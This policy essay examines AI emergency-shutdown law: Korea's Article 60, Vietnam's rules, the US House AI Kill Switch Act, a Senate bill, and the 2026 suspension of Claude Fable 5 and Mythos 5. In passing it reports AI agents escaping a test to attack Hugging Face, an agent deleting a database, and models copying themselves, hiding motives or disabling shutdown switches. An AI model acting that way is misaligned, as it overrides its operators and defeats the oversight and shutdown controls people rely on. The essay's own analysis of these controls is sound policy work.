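South Korea has had a law on emergency shutdowns since 2020. Under Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the Minister of Science and ICT may recommend that developers and providers adopt an emergency shutdown as a protective measure. The head of any central government agency can require developers, providers and users to activate it "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". They must comply unless they have good cause to refuse.

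The law requires companies to obey a shutdown order, but not to build the means to carry one out. If an agent is about to cut power to a hospital, an agency can order the company to shut it down, but the company may never have built a way to do so. It is unclear whether this would count as good cause for not complying.

Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because every central agency holds it and no dedicated institution supports it. A company would have to check whether a request is genuine, and two agencies might make conflicting requests. South Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, requires companies to respond to safety accidents but doesn't explicitly require them to be able to stop a system. It mentions emergency shutdowns only to fund research into how to implement them.

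Vietnam divides responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authority, which can also require a suspension when necessary. Systems that were already running when the law took effect have 12 to 18 months to comply. During that period, the authority can ask that they be shut down if they risk serious harm, even if no incident has occurred.

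### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no federal law about stopping AI systems in operation. An executive order from June 2026 invites developers to show the government their most advanced models before release, but rules out mandatory approval. California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to report serious incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law gives anyone the power to stop the model. In 2024, California's governor vetoed an earlier bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown".

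The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a bill that would require companies to build a kill switch for certain AI systems and to obey orders to stop them. It would apply to a system if its development used computing power worth more than $100 million and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

Within 90 days, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to write rules requiring these companies to maintain four abilities: to stop the model from producing outputs, to end users' access, to suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and to shut the system down. Companies would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The bill recognises four kinds:

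- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage
- concealment of the system's abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended

If the Secretary determines that such an incident has occurred, the department could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the model and its operating data, notify users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. Officials would then verify its compliance. Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for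 violating the rules on emergency orders.

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out each order, so the government would not have a switch of its own. The article also says companies would have to be able to take milder measures, such as reducing computing power or disabling a single ability, but the bill only requires the Secretary to consider mandating these. If the final rules left them out, a company might be unable to comply with an order for anything between suspending some users and shutting everything down.

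The bill does not explicitly require a company to use the switch unless ordered to. A company whose agent escapes would have to report the incident, but could leave the agent running until the Secretary intervened.

The bill also might not cover the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the attack began inside such a test. Whether the exclusion applies is open to dispute, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but does not define "other structured testing". In addition, the bill applies to technology that a company offers to others, and OpenAI had not released the model that most of the agents used.

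If the bill did cover OpenAI's agents, its usefulness would depend on which warning counted as an incident. A report on the events of 27 June would have been due on 12 July, the day after the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. A report on the forbidden internet access that staff noticed around 26 May would have been due about a month before the attack, in time for an order.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. In late November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the newly elected Congress takes over in January, when any unfinished bill lapses. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) adds that in June Moran had introduced a separate bill on reporting AI incidents.

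### The Senate's emergency button

Republican Senator John Kennedy has proposed an AI Emergency Button Act. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), it would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States, but the companies would decide when to use it.

On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected and instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI. Kennedy rejected that proposal because it could cause further delay. The Senate did not vote on the bill, so the objection is little indication of how many senators support it.

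The two American bills and the EU and Korean laws combine the three duties differently:

| | Build a way to stop | Use it when a risk appears | Obey an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Yes | Yes | Yes, to correct, withdraw or recall the system |
| Korea's Article 60 | Recommended | No | Yes, unless there is good cause to refuse |
| House bill | Yes | Not explicitly | Yes |
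| Senate bill | Yes | The company decides | No |

### Would a compulsory switch help?

Supporters of the House bill argue that nobody should have to rely on a company's promise that it can stop its system. One supporter quoted by Ted Lieu's office points out that no law currently guarantees that it can. Another expects developers who can monitor and shut down their agents to win customers in high-stakes areas. If so, many companies would build these controls without the law, which would mainly affect the rest.

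There is also a good case for letting the government order a stop. A company bears only part of the harm its agent does to others, but loses all the agent's revenue if it shuts the agent down. It may therefore wait too long even when it has a working off switch.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues the opposite in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion, and more likely to misuse it or cause unforeseen problems. Companies might also stop competing on safety once they meet the legal standard.

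His point about speed is convincing for attacks that take minutes. The Secretary would first have to learn of the incident, establish that it met the definition and consult two other officials. An order would be more useful against an agent that keeps running for days while its company hesitates. Thierer's worry about a minimum standard applies to most safety rules, and how much it matters depends on how much companies would do without such a standard.

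Thierer is less convincing when he describes the attack on Hugging Face as a system doing what someone had directed it to do, because the investigators from METR and Redwood found that the agents knew the attack was outside their task. The bill's posted text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part. Those dates weigh against concerns, also reported in *Reason*, that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to that one incident.

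Paul objects that the Senate bill's requirement is open-ended and could reach search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The House bill's thresholds would exclude most such software. But if a prescription checker runs on a large company's model, shutting down the model would also shut down the checker. Under the House bill, the Secretary must consider backup systems and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, so the final rules could reduce this danger.

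A central switch also cannot reach every copy of a model. Lieu's office says he has acknowledged that the bill as written does not affect open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. The developer cannot shut down those copies. In his survey, Perez found no law addressed to the websites that distribute such models. A rule for those websites could stop new downloads but would not affect existing copies.

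Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the related problem that a capable model might copy itself, hide its motives or disable the switch, and reports that researchers have caught models trying all three. Such behavior has been rare outside experiments so far. Among 1,213 incidents, Perez found only two systems that resisted interruption: a self-driving taxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the chatbot Grok, which kept returning to a political topic after its operators' first attempts to correct it. However, past incidents involved less capable systems, so they are weak evidence about future ones.

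Critics can also argue that the first problem to solve is what agents are allowed to do. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database in nine seconds, too fast for any official to order a stop, but a token with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion. Limits on permissions would therefore prevent many ordinary accidents that a shutdown law cannot. They can't fully replace such a law, because agents can break through them, as OpenAI's agents did. Someone then has to stop the agents, and a duty to build shutdown controls makes it more likely that someone can.

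A duty to build a shutdown switch is easier to defend than a power to order shutdowns, because it leaves the decision to stop with people who know the system. The switch does little harm if nobody presses it without good reason, but officials who can order shutdowns can do serious harm if they act on weak evidence or stop too much.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government intervened in this way in June 2026, without a law designed for this. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies.

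On 12 June, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic then withdrew the models from everyone. According to an Axios report that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

The government justified the directive by citing a demonstrated way to bypass the safeguards. It disclosed no specific finding about national security. It has not published the directive or stated its legal basis, so outsiders know about it mainly from Anthropic's statement and press reports.

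Anthropic had no way to separate users by nationality. An online service usually knows a customer's email address, payment details and approximate location, but none of these proves citizenship. Suppose a million people use a model from internet addresses in the United States, and 5% are foreign nationals. Blocking all foreign addresses would still give those 50,000 people access that the directive prohibits, and it would shut out American citizens abroad. If a business customer builds the model into its own product, the model's provider may not know who the users are.

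A company that had verified its users' identities could have carried out a narrower stop. The identity binding that makes agents traceable has this advantage, but in this case the company would have had to collect proof of citizenship from every user in advance. Most users would give up a lot of privacy to prepare for an order that may never be issued.

Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

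The most important objection, if correct, is that an attacker who loses access to Fable 5 could switch to another model, so the suspension would prevent little harm. If Fable 5 was considerably better than other models at finding weaknesses in software, the suspension may have gained valuable time. The lack of demonstrated harm is a weaker objection, because an intervention meant to prevent harm must come before it. Outsiders cannot settle the question because the government has not published its evidence.

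The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 by 26 June. Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the directive, having trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass. The filter suggests that the problem was real enough to need a repair, and that a repair much narrower than a complete withdrawal was possible. It does not show that the narrower repair was ready on 12 June, when the directive was issued.

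Perez notes that this return was gradual and depended on evidence, and that existing laws on stopping AI barely cover such returns. Testing the new filter could show whether it blocked the known bypass, but not whether another bypass existed.

### Review and compensation after a wrongful stop

A stop can be wrongful because the evidence was too weak, or overbroad because it affected more people than the danger required. The June directive may have been overbroad even if the government was right about the bypass, since it cut off American users whom it did not target.

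The House bill would have set stricter conditions than the government met in June. The Secretary would have to determine that a covered incident had occurred, and a demonstration that someone can bypass a filter would probably not qualify. The order would have to be proportionate, and the Secretary would have to explain it in a report to Congress. But the bill would not prevent the government from using export controls again.

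A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the Secretary would then have five days to answer. No answer would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. It would have to obey in the meantime, because asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

A company that earns $500 million a year from its system, the minimum for the bill to apply, would lose about $1.4 million of revenue for each day of a complete shutdown. If it uses the full 48 hours and the Secretary takes five days to respond, it would lose almost $10 million before getting its first answer. A shutdown as long as Fable 5's would cost about $26 million and might end before a court ruled.

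The daily penalty for disobeying is much larger than this company's daily revenue, so the company would have a strong reason to comply. But a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from the system would lose more revenue by shutting it down than it would lose by paying the maximum fine of $20 million a day. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, but that would take time.

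The bill also sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting it. Congress could require an order to lapse after a few days unless the Secretary renewed it with new evidence. A short first order would give officials time to investigate a suspicion without letting them leave a system off because nobody wanted to take responsibility for restarting it.

There is no provision for compensation either. This matters for the decision to order a shutdown as well as for the company's losses. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a system is about to cause $1 billion of harm, and a needless shutdown would cost its developer and users $100 million. The expected benefit of a shutdown is $50 million and the expected loss is $95 million, so officials should look for a milder measure. But if they would be blamed for a disaster and pay nothing for a needless shutdown, they have a reason to order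 the shutdown anyway.

Paying compensation for every mistaken order would counter this, but it could also make officials hesitate in a real emergency. One compromise would be to pay only when the order was unreasonable given the evidence at the time, or clearly broader than necessary. An independent reviewer would need to see that evidence, even if part of it had to stay secret. In the June case, the reviewer could have asked whether the government knew that Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, and whether it had considered asking for a better filter first.

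Users would be harder to compensate than the developer. If the bakeries' agent loses its model and they run out of flour, they would have to show how much of their loss the shutdown caused. They could protect themselves by having the agent switch to another company's model. But the same switch would keep a harmful agent running after an authority had rightly shut down its first model. The authority would then have to identify the agent and order its deployer to stop it.
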